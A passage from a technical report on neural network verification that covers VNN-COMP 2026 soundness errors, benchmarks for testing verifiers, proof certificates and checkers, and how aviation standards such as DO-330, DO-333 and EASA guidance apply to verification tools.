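Knowing the correct answer also makes timeouts more informative. When a verifier times out on an ordinary instance, the property may be false. Here the property is true on every instance, unless some of the numerically checked labels are wrong, so α,β-CROWN failed to prove a true property on each of the 32 instances it left unanswered.

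To find out what makes such instances hard, Troxell and colleagues compute a *difficulty profile* of five quantities without using any verifier. The values in brackets are for the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with the claim that f(x) < 1.5 on −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, where the margin is 1.5 − f(x).

- The smallest margin found by sampling inputs (0.5).
- The interval gap, which is the difference between that margin and the lower limit from interval arithmetic, divided by the size of the margin. Intervals give a lower limit of −0.5, so the gap is (0.5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 2.
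- The share of unstable neurons (100%).
- The logarithm of the number of clearly different slopes that the margin has within the region (ln 2, for the slopes 1 and −1).
- The effective number of inputs that affect the margin (1). For slopes g₁, g₂ and so on, it is (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ², averaged over the sampled points. Slopes of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give 9/3 = 3.

The profile distinguishes timeouts that look the same in a results table. In a set of handwritten-digit networks from VNN-COMP, the last 16 instances had interval gaps of at least 200,000, far above the others, which suggests loose bounds. In another set, seven instances that at most two verifiers could prove had more than 1,000 effective inputs. A high share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when there were few effective inputs, so the common practice of judging difficulty by the number of unstable neurons alone is not always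 reliable.

A verifier can also time out when the region comes close to a counterexample. On one type of polynomial network, α,β-CROWN proved all five instances when the region stopped 0.005 short of a known point on the boundary between classes, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001. The proofs took about 7 or 8 seconds on average, while the other runs reached the 300-second limit.

These patterns come from a few hundred instances, with few repeated seeds. Troxell and colleagues do not present the profile as a complete explanation of running times. The profile can suggest whether tighter bounds or a better choice of splits is more likely to help, but it cannot show whether an unproved property is true.

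### Logic formulas and split neurons

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks check verifiers in other ways. One is SAT ReLU, for which Edoardo Manino turned logic formulas into networks. He generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, with 2 to 100 variables, and knew the answers in advance. The translation is simple enough to check by hand. For instance, the clause "a or b or not c" can become the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which outputs 1 for the one combination of true and false values that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other seven.

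The solvable formulas test for false proofs, and the others test whether a verifier can prove anything. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 formulas correctly. NNV and n2v found all 50 solutions but did not prove any of the other 50 formulas unsolvable, so their lack of errors is weak evidence that their proofs are reliable. The test is also limited to networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs.

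ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, starts from an existing instance and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by making stable neurons unstable. As an illustration, take a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that it is always on. One can replace ReLU(z) with

ReLU(2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)).

The two inner terms add up to z − 2, so the result is still ReLU(z). But each inner neuron can now be on or off, and the verifier may have to split on them.

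The true answer may be unknown, but rewriting the network must not change it, apart from rounding. If a verifier proves the original property and finds a valid counterexample in the rewritten network, one of its answers is wrong. If it wrongly verifies both versions, the test misses the error. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 120 instances of this benchmark, and the organisers recorded errors only for Agate.

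According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT uses another check, which does not require a known answer. It runs sample inputs through the network and tests whether the values lie within the verifier's computed bounds. If a neuron's upper bound is 0.8 and some input gives 1, the bound is wrong. This check works on a user's own network, but it would not have caught the "or" bug, where the program combined the results wrongly even though every bound could be right.

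### Errors in VNN-COMP 2026

The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 recorded these errors on the 3,373 instances of the main track:

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), planted counterexamples (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54), malware (2), aircraft advisories (1), control (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
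| ACT | 10 | Shifted digit images (7), aircraft advisories (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Planted counterexamples |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV, n2v | 0 | |

In these counts, the organisers combine false "verified" answers with "falsified" answers that came with an invalid counterexample or none. CORA's one error, for example, concerns a property that is false, because CORA correctly verified all 50 SAT ReLU instances that have no counterexample. Either CORA reported the false property as verified, or it reported a counterexample that failed the check, and the published totals do not distinguish the two. A user who relies on proofs would need to know which, as in the 2025 dispute over tolerances.

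Some of these errors do not affect the ranking, because a tool loses 150 points for each error but its score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. NeuralSAT finished fourth overall despite making 86 errors on the sentence classifiers. Its 963 correct answers there were worth 9,630 points, so the 65th error brought its score to zero and the other 21 had no effect.

The row for planted counterexamples refers to a 2026 version of *SoundnessBench* with 60 instances on two networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them and Vibecheck for 39. A planted point no longer tests a verifier's proofs once the verifier can find it. The 2026 version also uses only common layers such as convolutions and ReLUs, and leaves out pooling, tanh and transformers, the three kinds of network in which the original exposed bugs.

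Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth where a benchmark has them, and they list more rigorous soundness checks among their ideas for future competitions.

### A verifier written by an AI model

Vibecheck, the runner-up, is the only one of the 13 entrants whose developers describe it as AI-written. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a person told an AI model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, what the program should do and the model wrote the code. Other teams may also have used AI tools without mentioning it. Vibecheck combines several established techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

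Vibecheck had no errors in either track. The competition counted one error for α,β-CROWN and 58 for nnenum, an older verifier from the same group as Vibecheck. So there is no sign in these results that AI-written code made Vibecheck less sound than its rivals.

They are also a weaker test of Vibecheck's proofs than the totals suggest. Together, the tools found counterexamples to at least 1,183 properties in the main track. Vibecheck itself found counterexamples to 1,161 of these, in many cases perhaps before it attempted a proof. That leaves 22 properties known to be false that it could have wrongly reported as "verified" but did not. If it had an independent 10% chance of a false proof on each, it would still have had about a 10% chance of producing no false proofs. Also, 14 of the 22 come from the traffic-sign benchmark, on which no tool proved anything.

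The same reasoning applies to tools that people wrote. If a verifier is good at finding counterexamples, there are few false properties left that it could wrongly report as "verified" and so expose a flaw in its proofs.

### What a clean test record supports

The 137 planted instances on plain ReLU networks are a better test, since they contain counterexamples that standard attacks miss. None of the tested verifiers wrongly verified any of them. If a verifier had an independent probability q of wrongly verifying each instance, it would wrongly verify none of the 137 with probability (1 − q)^137. This is below 5% when q is 2.2% or more, so one might conclude that q is probably smaller.

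But the 137 instances are not independent, because they come from only 16 networks and a fault usually affects a whole network at once. For example, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all nine planted instances on one pooling network. If each network counts as one trial, the same calculation excludes only error rates above about 17%. Even this assumes that the verifier would have finished in time to give a false proof.

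The test networks also differ from those in use. They have between 10 and 75 inputs and were trained on random labels. The designers kept them small so that verifiers could get far enough to make mistakes. Like the odd artificial inputs that software testers feed a program, these networks are a sensible way to find bugs, but they can't be used to estimate how often a verifier is wrong about an aircraft controller.

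Bugs are also spread unevenly across layer types. All the false proofs in *SoundnessBench* came from the 69 instances with pooling, tanh, sigmoid or transformer layers, and none from the 137 with plain ReLUs. Fewer people use the code for less common layers, and fewer tools support them, so there are fewer chances to check one tool against another. A clean record on ReLU networks is therefore no reason to trust the same verifier on a transformer. Common features can also fail when combined with a less common setting, as the "or" bug shows.

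A user can narrow these gaps by planting counterexamples in small networks that have the same layers, property format and settings as the real one. The training method is public, and *SoundnessBench* recommends using it for settings that its own networks do not cover. The test is informative only if the verifier can also prove true properties of those networks.

### What a quick fix leaves open

Developers reply that they fix reported bugs quickly, and the record largely supports this. The auto_LiRPA team corrected the pooling fault, Troxell and colleagues thank the developers of the unnamed verifier for their fast response, and Agate's author has fixed its counterexample bug and extended its tests. *SoundnessBench* argues that well-developed verifiers are sound in most cases and that such tests are mainly useful for catching mistakes when developers add new features.

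Fixing a bug does not correct results that people have already published or relied on. Anyone who verified a network with overlapping pooling windows before the auto_LiRPA fix needs to repeat the verification, whether they used α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT or another program built on the library. They will know this only if they recorded which version they used and hear about the bug.

In the other two cases, even a careful user cannot identify the affected results. The cause of Marabou's errors on tanh and transformer networks is unknown, so it is unclear which of its other results from that period are affected. The verifier with the "or" bug has not been publicly named, so its users cannot tell from the paper that their old "verified" answers may be false.

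## Proof certificates that a second program can check

A *proof certificate* is a record of a verifier's proof that a separate, simpler program can check. If a verifier stored one for each "verified" answer, users could recheck their old answers after a bug fix. Verifiers already provide evidence for "falsified" answers by reporting an input that violates the property. Solvers for logic formulas commonly produce proof certificates, but neural network verifiers began to do so only in 2022.

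### A certificate for the small example

Take the earlier claim that f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. To prove it, the verifier supposes that some x in the region gives f ≥ 1.5 and shows that this is impossible in every case. The certificate is a *proof tree*, in which each branching point records a split and each leaf shows why one case contains no violation. Here the tree has one split and two leaves:

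- If x ≥ 0, then f = x, so a violation would need 1.5 ≤ f = x ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then f = −x, so a violation would need 1.5 ≤ f = −x ≤ 1.

The verifier stores multipliers that turn a leaf's constraints into an obvious contradiction, so that a program can check the leaf without searching. In the case x ≥ 0, the constraints are f − x = 0, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and f ≥ 1.5. Multiplying the equation by −1 gives x − f = 0. Since x is at most 1 and f is at least 1.5, x − f is at most −0.5 and cannot be 0.

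For a larger network, write the equations as A·v = 0, where each variable vᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The verifier supplies a list w with one multiplier for each equation. The checker computes the coefficients of the combined equation, c = wᵀA, and then the largest value that its left-hand side can take:

Σ cᵢuᵢ (over all cᵢ > 0) + Σ cᵢlᵢ (over all cᵢ < 0).

If this is below zero, the equations have no solution within the limits. Such a list of multipliers is called a *Farkas certificate*, after a lemma which guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

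Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example with less obvious multipliers. The inputs satisfy 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. One neuron has input b₁ and output y₁, and it feeds another neuron with input b₂. When both are on, three of the equations are

x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, −2y₁ − b₂ = 0, b₁ − y₁ = 0.

Multiplying them by −2, 1 and −2 and adding the results gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. Since b₂ is at least 0, the left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so this case is impossible.

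Even the small example needs one nonlinear step. When x ≥ 0, the second neuron's input, −x, is at most 0, so its output is 0. The certificate records this step as a *lemma*, which contains the multipliers that prove the limit on the input and names the ReLU rule that gives the limit on the output. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

A property can have many valid certificates. For instance, the linear bounds used earlier on this network rule out a violation without any split. Two runs with different seeds may therefore produce different certificates, and either one proves the property.

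### How Marabou produces proofs

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to the verifier Marabou. Marabou uses the simplex method, which solves linear constraints by adding multiples of equations to one another. Every equation it reaches is a combination of the original ones, so Marabou only has to record the multipliers. When it tightens a limit on a variable, it updates one stored list of multipliers for that limit instead of keeping a proof of every intermediate step.

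The checker then goes through the tree:

1. It confirms that the root matches the original network and property.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the "on" and "off" cases of a ReLU in the network.
3. It checks each lemma against the list of permitted rules.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations and confirms that the result is a contradiction.

The checker never has to choose a split or find a multiplier, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. It also needs no division, which makes it less prone to rounding errors.

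In a test on 180 ACAS Xu instances, Marabou verified 113 and produced a certificate for each. The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves in total, and only 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, failed the check. But a certificate is valid only if all its leaves pass, and 16 of the 113 certificates (14%) had at least one leaf that failed.

A property can still be true when the check of its proof fails. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 failed cases to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, and it proved each in under 20 seconds. They therefore suggest using a fast verifier for most of the proof and a slower, more precise solver for the leaves that fail the check.

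Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than finding them. But the researchers had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the true overhead of certificates may be higher. Marabou also simplified each question before it began recording the proof, and the certificate did not cover that step.

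The multipliers also show which constraints a contradiction depends on. A verifier could use this information to avoid similar cases later in the search, as many logic solvers do, and the information might remain useful after a restart.

### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's checker is a C++ program that calculates with rounded numbers, so it could have faults of its own. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new checker written in Imandra, a system that calculates with exact numbers and lets programmers both run a program and prove theorems about it.

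They prove that if the checker accepts a tree, the equations, limits and ReLU constraints at its root have no solution. The main steps are to show that valid multipliers rule out any solution at a leaf and that each split covers every solution of the case it divides.

The researchers compared the two checkers on a network that predicts vehicle collisions and on robot controllers. Both checkers accepted every proof.

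| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to find a proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for Marabou's checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker took almost five times as long to check a proof as Marabou took to find it. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic and slow data structures are the main causes. They left out another 50 proofs because the files were 5 MB or larger.

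The theorem does not yet cover everything Marabou does. The Imandra program can process the ReLU lemmas, but nobody has proved that part correct, so the experiments ran without them. The theorem also starts from the equations, not from the network file or the engineer's specification. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend it to both.

### Why certificates can be very large

Short certificates probably cannot exist for every true property. Whether a network has a counterexample is a question in NP, the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The counterexample is that proof. A "verified" result means the answer is "no", and coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a proof.

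Because the question is NP-complete, a format with short certificates for every true property would provide short proofs of "no" for every question in NP, which would make NP and coNP equal. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, then in any format some true properties need certificates whose length grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the question.

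Many useful properties may still have short certificates, but size is already a practical problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original method produced an average of 302,021 lists of multipliers per ACAS Xu proof. Each list has about 600 entries for a network with 300 neurons, so an average proof would take up about 1.4 GB at eight bytes per entry. With 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 instances. By comparison, the best tools in the 2026 competition, which did not have to produce certificates, needed at most about two minutes per instance.

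Much of a proof is unnecessary because the verifier stores lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear which ones will be needed. The new method works backwards from each leaf and deletes every lemma that no contradiction depends on. It then looks for contradictions that would hold with fewer lemmas.

To see how this second step works, suppose the claim were f(x) < 2.5 and the verifier had still split at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, the equation is x + ReLU(−x) − f = 0, and violating the claim requires f ≥ 2.5. With the lemma that the second neuron outputs 0, the left-hand side is at most 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −1.5. Without the lemma, that neuron can output up to 1, so the left-hand side is at most 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5. That still contradicts the equation, so the lemma can be removed.

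The table gives average results for the version that the paper calls its best-performing one. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Checking time | Change in Marabou's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66 s → 8 s | +8% |
| Control systems (Cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 14 s → 3 s | +20% |
| Digit classifier (Cora) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 s → 365 s | +10% |
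| Max-pooling and leaky ReLU | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.3 s → 0.1 s | +7% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | +8% |

The change made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking about 30% to 88% faster, but increased running time by 7% to 20% on all but one benchmark. Before the change, checking a proof for the digit classifier took longer than finding it.

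Smaller proofs also allowed Marabou to finish more instances. When it only deleted unused lemmas, it no longer ran out of memory on any ACAS Xu instance, and the number it verified rose from 82 to 107. Another 29 instances reached the five-hour limit.

Another way to get a smaller proof is to start from a smaller network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, merge neurons that have similar bounds. Suppose two neurons both output values between 0.8 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 3. The smaller network can replace both neurons with their combined contribution, an interval from 4 to 5. The certificate then contains a proof that the smaller network allows every output of the original and a proof that the smaller network satisfies the property. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in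 progress and have not yet measured how much it saves.

### Storing only the splits

The certificate in Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) lists only which neurons are on and which are off at each leaf, and omits the multipliers. The checker builds the equations from the network file and uses the optimiser Gurobi to confirm that no leaf contains a violation.

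Most branch-and-bound verifiers already make this list as they split neurons, so the format works for several tools, and the researchers added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. They tested it on 400 true properties of 16 fully connected and convolutional networks, with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters. Within 1,000 seconds, NeuralSAT and the new checker found and checked proofs for 363 of the properties, while Marabou and its own checker did so for 70.

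Some of this difference comes from the verifiers rather than the checkers. For a fairer comparison, the researchers ran both checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. The longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

The new checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. The 800 lines don't include Gurobi, the large commercial program that the checker uses to check the leaves, which works with rounded numbers and tolerances. If Gurobi wrongly reports that a leaf contains no violation, the checker will accept a false proof. α,β-CROWN also uses Gurobi on some problems, so a fault in Gurobi could affect both the search and the check. Duong and colleagues point out that a user could check the leaves with several optimisers.

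Short certificates also leave more work for the checker. NeuralSAT's proofs have 95 leaves on average, and their leaf problems have about 600 neurons that can still be on or off, while α,β-CROWN's proofs average 230 leaves with about 400 such neurons. Gurobi may have to split on these neurons itself, so a check can run out of time, and whether it finishes may depend on Gurobi's seed and settings. The checker accepted between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs, depending on the verifier and its settings. The paper attributes the checker's failures to large trees and difficult leaves.

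### What is available in 2026

| Verifier | Networks with certificates | Contents of the certificate | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Mostly small fully connected networks with ReLU or similar functions | Splits, lemmas and multipliers | Marabou's own, or Imandra for proofs without lemmas |
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, as adapted by Duong and colleagues | Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without residual connections | Splits on neurons | A short Python program and Gurobi |
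| ny | Fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons | Linear constraints and exact multipliers | A separate program called Clean |

alabsystems' *ny* is a verifier by Andrew Yates, still at an early stage of development. When it can issue a certificate, it recalculates its bound in exact fractions, so rounding in the original search does not matter. Its introductory example happens to be a network that computes |x|, with a certificate that includes the multiplier 1/2. The checker, Clean, is a separate program, but the same project publishes it, so the two are less independent than programs from different groups.

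*ny* also has certificates for all 50 unsolvable formulas in the SAT ReLU benchmark. A logic solver produced these proofs, and a checker in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, replayed them.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which network a certificate applies to. Usually an engineer writes a network in one program, exports it to a file and verifies the file with another program. Each conversion can change the network slightly, for example by handling the edges of an image differently, so the certificate may be valid for a different network from the one in use. TorchLean defines the network inside Lean and uses that one definition to run it, compute bounds and check certificates. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and accepts their results only if Lean can check them against the definition. The proof does not cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors.

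None of the three options in the table covers tanh or transformer layers, although *SoundnessBench* found false proofs on both. Certificates are most widely available for plain ReLU networks, where the verifiers it tested gave no false proofs.

VNN-COMP awards the same points for a "verified" answer with or without a certificate, so developers have little competitive reason to change this. In competition mode, *ny* turns certificates off to verify as many instances as possible.

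### What a checked certificate settles

Once a checker has accepted a certificate, it no longer matters which seed, settings, hardware or software version produced it, or whether the verifier has bugs. Rerunning a faulty verifier until it reports "verified" also becomes less risky, because the checker can reject a false result.

Certificates would also make portfolios more useful. A user could accept a certified proof from any tool, even one with a poor record, instead of requiring two verifiers to agree. If ACT had supplied certificates for its 200 unconfirmed answers on vision transformers, users could check them without waiting for another tool to confirm or refute them.

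If a developer later announces a bug, a user who has stored the certificates needs to act only if the bug is in the checker. The user can then run a corrected checker on the stored files without repeating the search.

The result still depends on the checker, including any optimiser it calls, and on how the checker represents the network and property. If auto_LiRPA's faulty bounds for pooling layers had led to a false proof, a checker that built its own correct equations from the network file would have rejected it, but one that used the same wrong description of the layer could have accepted it. A checker also cannot detect that an engineer has entered the wrong input range.

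Even when a proof is checked with exact fractions, it applies to the network as computed in real-number arithmetic, and the deployed network rounds its results. The certificate therefore still has to prove the property with a margin for rounding.

Producing certificates takes time and memory, so it can increase the number of "unknown" answers, which have no certificate. If a tool reports "verified" but its certificate fails the check, the user should count the instance as unknown until an exact solver has repaired the proof or another run has produced a valid one. A results table should therefore give separate counts of "verified" answers and of those with a certificate that passed the check. In the first Marabou experiment, the counts were 113 and 97 before the repairs.

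## What safety standards ask of verification tools

An engineer who wants to use a "verified" answer as evidence for an aircraft system has to convince an aviation authority that the tool that produced it is reliable. The rules for this are older than neural network verifiers. The US standards body RTCA published DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and several supplements in December 2011, according to *Practical Uses of Formal Methods in Development of Airborne Software* (2016). One supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to write or check software.

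### How DO-330 grades a tool

A tool needs *qualification*, a documented demonstration that it does its job, when it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The amount of work depends on what a fault in the tool could do and on the level of the software. Level A means that a software failure could be catastrophic, and level D that its effects would be minor. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, sets out the scheme, shown here in simplified form:

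| What a fault in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers also rely on the tool to cut other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier can't introduce an error into the network because it only reads it, but a false "verified" result would leave an error undetected. An "unknown" result doesn't carry this risk because it leaves the property unproven. A verifier used only to check properties therefore needs TQL-5, the lowest tool qualification level, even for a level A system. If engineers also use its proofs to justify dropping other tests, it needs TQL-4 for levels A and B.

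A verifier could require TQL-1 if its output becomes part of the airborne software. This would happen if an engineer let a network act only inside the input boxes that the verifier has proved, switched to a simpler controller elsewhere, and stored the list of boxes on the aircraft. A wrong box would then be an error that the verifier introduced into the software.

At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool has to do and where it will run, then tests it against those requirements. The user doesn't have to inspect the source code or the developers' process. This makes qualification feasible for research software, but the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. The pooling fault in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced false proofs on some networks, yet neither tool wrongly verified any of the ten planted instances on another network with the same layers. Both tools would have passed a qualification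 test based on that network alone.

At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the requirements also cover the tools a developer uses to build the verification tool. FAS, a user group of RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, explains that a tool that can introduce errors into another tool needs the same qualification level as that tool, unless someone verifies its output. Claude Code, which wrote most of Vibecheck, would presumably count as such a tool. To qualify Vibecheck at TQL-4, its developers would have to verify the generated code or qualify Claude Code, which would be much harder.

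Independent verification of a tool's output can also remove the need to qualify the tool. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a discussion paper from the same user group, applies this principle both to tools that might miss an error and to tools that might introduce one. A qualified program that checks proof certificates could independently verify the output of a neural network verifier. In 2017 Lucas Wagner and colleagues tried both routes on Kind 2, a program that checks models of avionics software. They prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 and, separately, had it produce certificates for a checker. Agreement between two verifiers would be a weaker reason to skip qualification, because many verifiers share code.

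### What DO-333 adds

DO-330 deals with whether a program works, while DO-333 deals with whether the method behind it is valid. DO-333 sets three conditions for a formal analysis.

The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so it would have been hard to show that it met this requirement.

The user must also justify that the method is sound. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes the guidance, under which an analysis is formal only if it never reports a false property as true. The justification is short for branch and bound, because every bound is valid and the cases cover the whole region. SobolBox and the statistical methods in NNV and n2v could not meet the guidance's condition.

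Finally, the user must state and justify the assumptions. Most verifiers assume that the network calculates with real numbers, so the user would have to add a margin for rounding, as Murray does.

DO-333 allows a sound method to stop without an answer. A timeout therefore does not rule out using a verifier in certification, provided that the engineer uses testing or another analysis to check the unverified property.

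Neural network verification usually involves a chain of programs, including an optimiser such as Gurobi and the program that exports the network. *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, a NASA study, examined how to reduce the risks of such chains in other formal methods. It also simulated the qualification of two tool sets under DO-330. A proof about an aircraft's neural network depends on every program in the chain, so qualifying only the verifier would leave the export step unchecked.

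### Seeds, time limits and versions

Neither DO-330 nor DO-333 sets a number of seeds to try or a minimum time limit. They cover many kinds of tools and methods, so the user has to address these settings under broader requirements. One requires the user to describe how they will run the tool, including its options and parameter values, and the seed, batch size and time limit belong in that description.

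DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, meaning those that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Read strictly, this rule would exclude a verifier that picks a new random seed for each run. It might also exclude any verifier with a time limit, since a busy machine may get less done before the limit. But the US Federal Aviation Administration interpreted the rule more loosely in a 2003 order, which allowed a tool's output to vary as long as every possible output was correct.

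Under that interpretation, a sound verifier could qualify even if its answers change with the seed, but a verifier that contradicts itself could not.

DO-330 is stricter about versions. Qualification applies to one identified version in a stated environment, and after a change the user has to work out what the change affects. This is necessary because a new version can bring back old errors. The software verifier ESBMC's false "verified" answers, for example, disappeared in one yearly version and returned in the next. The rule also limits the value of competition results as evidence, since a good score for α,β-CROWN's competition version does not qualify the main version.

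### New guidance for machine learning in Europe

The 2011 standards assume that engineers write software from detailed requirements, but trained networks are not produced that way. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes two resulting gaps. First, engineers cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement. Second, the usual measure of test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, easily reaches 100% for a neural network without revealing unintended behaviour.

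The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aviation industry are writing guidance to fill these gaps, but most of it is still in draft:

- **EASA's concept paper.** Issue 2 came out in March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance, though the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects. A proposed Issue 3 followed on 3 June 2026 and adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.
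- **EASA's proposed rules.** The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.
- **ED-324/ARP6983.** EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International are writing this standard jointly. In EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), the organisation invited comments on a draft. At that time SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. By that month the plan had moved to the end of 2026, according to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. EUROCAE has scheduled a report with supporting information for June 2027.

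ED-324/ARP6983 covers formal methods. Cofer, a member of the standard's committee who works at Collins Aerospace, gave an early outline of its process in 2023. In that outline, engineers first show that the trained model generalises to new inputs, is stable under small changes, and behaves well near the edge of its intended operating conditions. They later show that the program keeps these properties when it runs on the aircraft's hardware. If the final standard keeps this second step, a proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic would not be enough.

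Cofer argues that simple networks could be ready even for level A systems. By "simple" he means networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings with known limits, not camera images. Engineers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. His list of suitable verifiers includes α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet.

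MathWorks presents a method that Collins later developed for proving a limit on the error of such networks. It divides the input space into regions, tries to prove the limit in each one, and repeats this at different resolutions. An unfinished run can therefore still show a certification authority which regions remain unproved.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also describes when AI-based tools need qualification, applying the principle from DO-330. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, and other tools need it in proportion to the risk. Most verifiers are not AI systems, so this passage does not directly cover them. The paper lists robustness testing and configuration control among the evidence for an AI-based system, but it doesn't mention seeds, time limits or properties that a verifier leaves undecided.

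### The bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial neural network in the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summary concludes that formal methods can help meet several key objectives in the agency's concept paper, including stability and robustness, but that the tools need to scale better.

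Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe the verification of such an estimator. Two of its requirements are stability and monotonicity. A stability requirement can take this form, where f(x) is the predicted life and x₀ is an input from the test data:

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ Δ for every x within distance δ of x₀.

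Suppose the network predicts 100 hours at x₀ and Δ is 10 hours. The verifier must prove that the prediction stays between 90 and 110 hours, which is a pair of linear constraints on the output. A counterexample is an input that gives less than 90 *or* more than 110, and the bug that Troxell and colleagues found affected properties with this kind of "or". A qualification test for this use would need to include cases that violate only one of the two limits.

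A condition indicator tracks the state of the bearing. The monotonicity requirement applies to the indicator's sequence of values over a time window, not to the effect of a single reading on the prediction.

Engineers want these properties to hold for every possible input, but Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with local ones around the points of the test dataset. This lets them use existing verifiers but weakens the claim. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the verifier proves a property within 0.01 of a test point in every dimension. The proof covers 0.02²⁰ of the input space, or about 10⁻³⁴, and a thousand such proofs cover at most about 10⁻³¹. Real readings occupy only a small part of that space, so the proofs may still cover many realistic inputs, but this needs separate evidence. Kirov and colleagues left the evidence for replacing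 global properties with local ones, and a limit on the resulting error, to future work.

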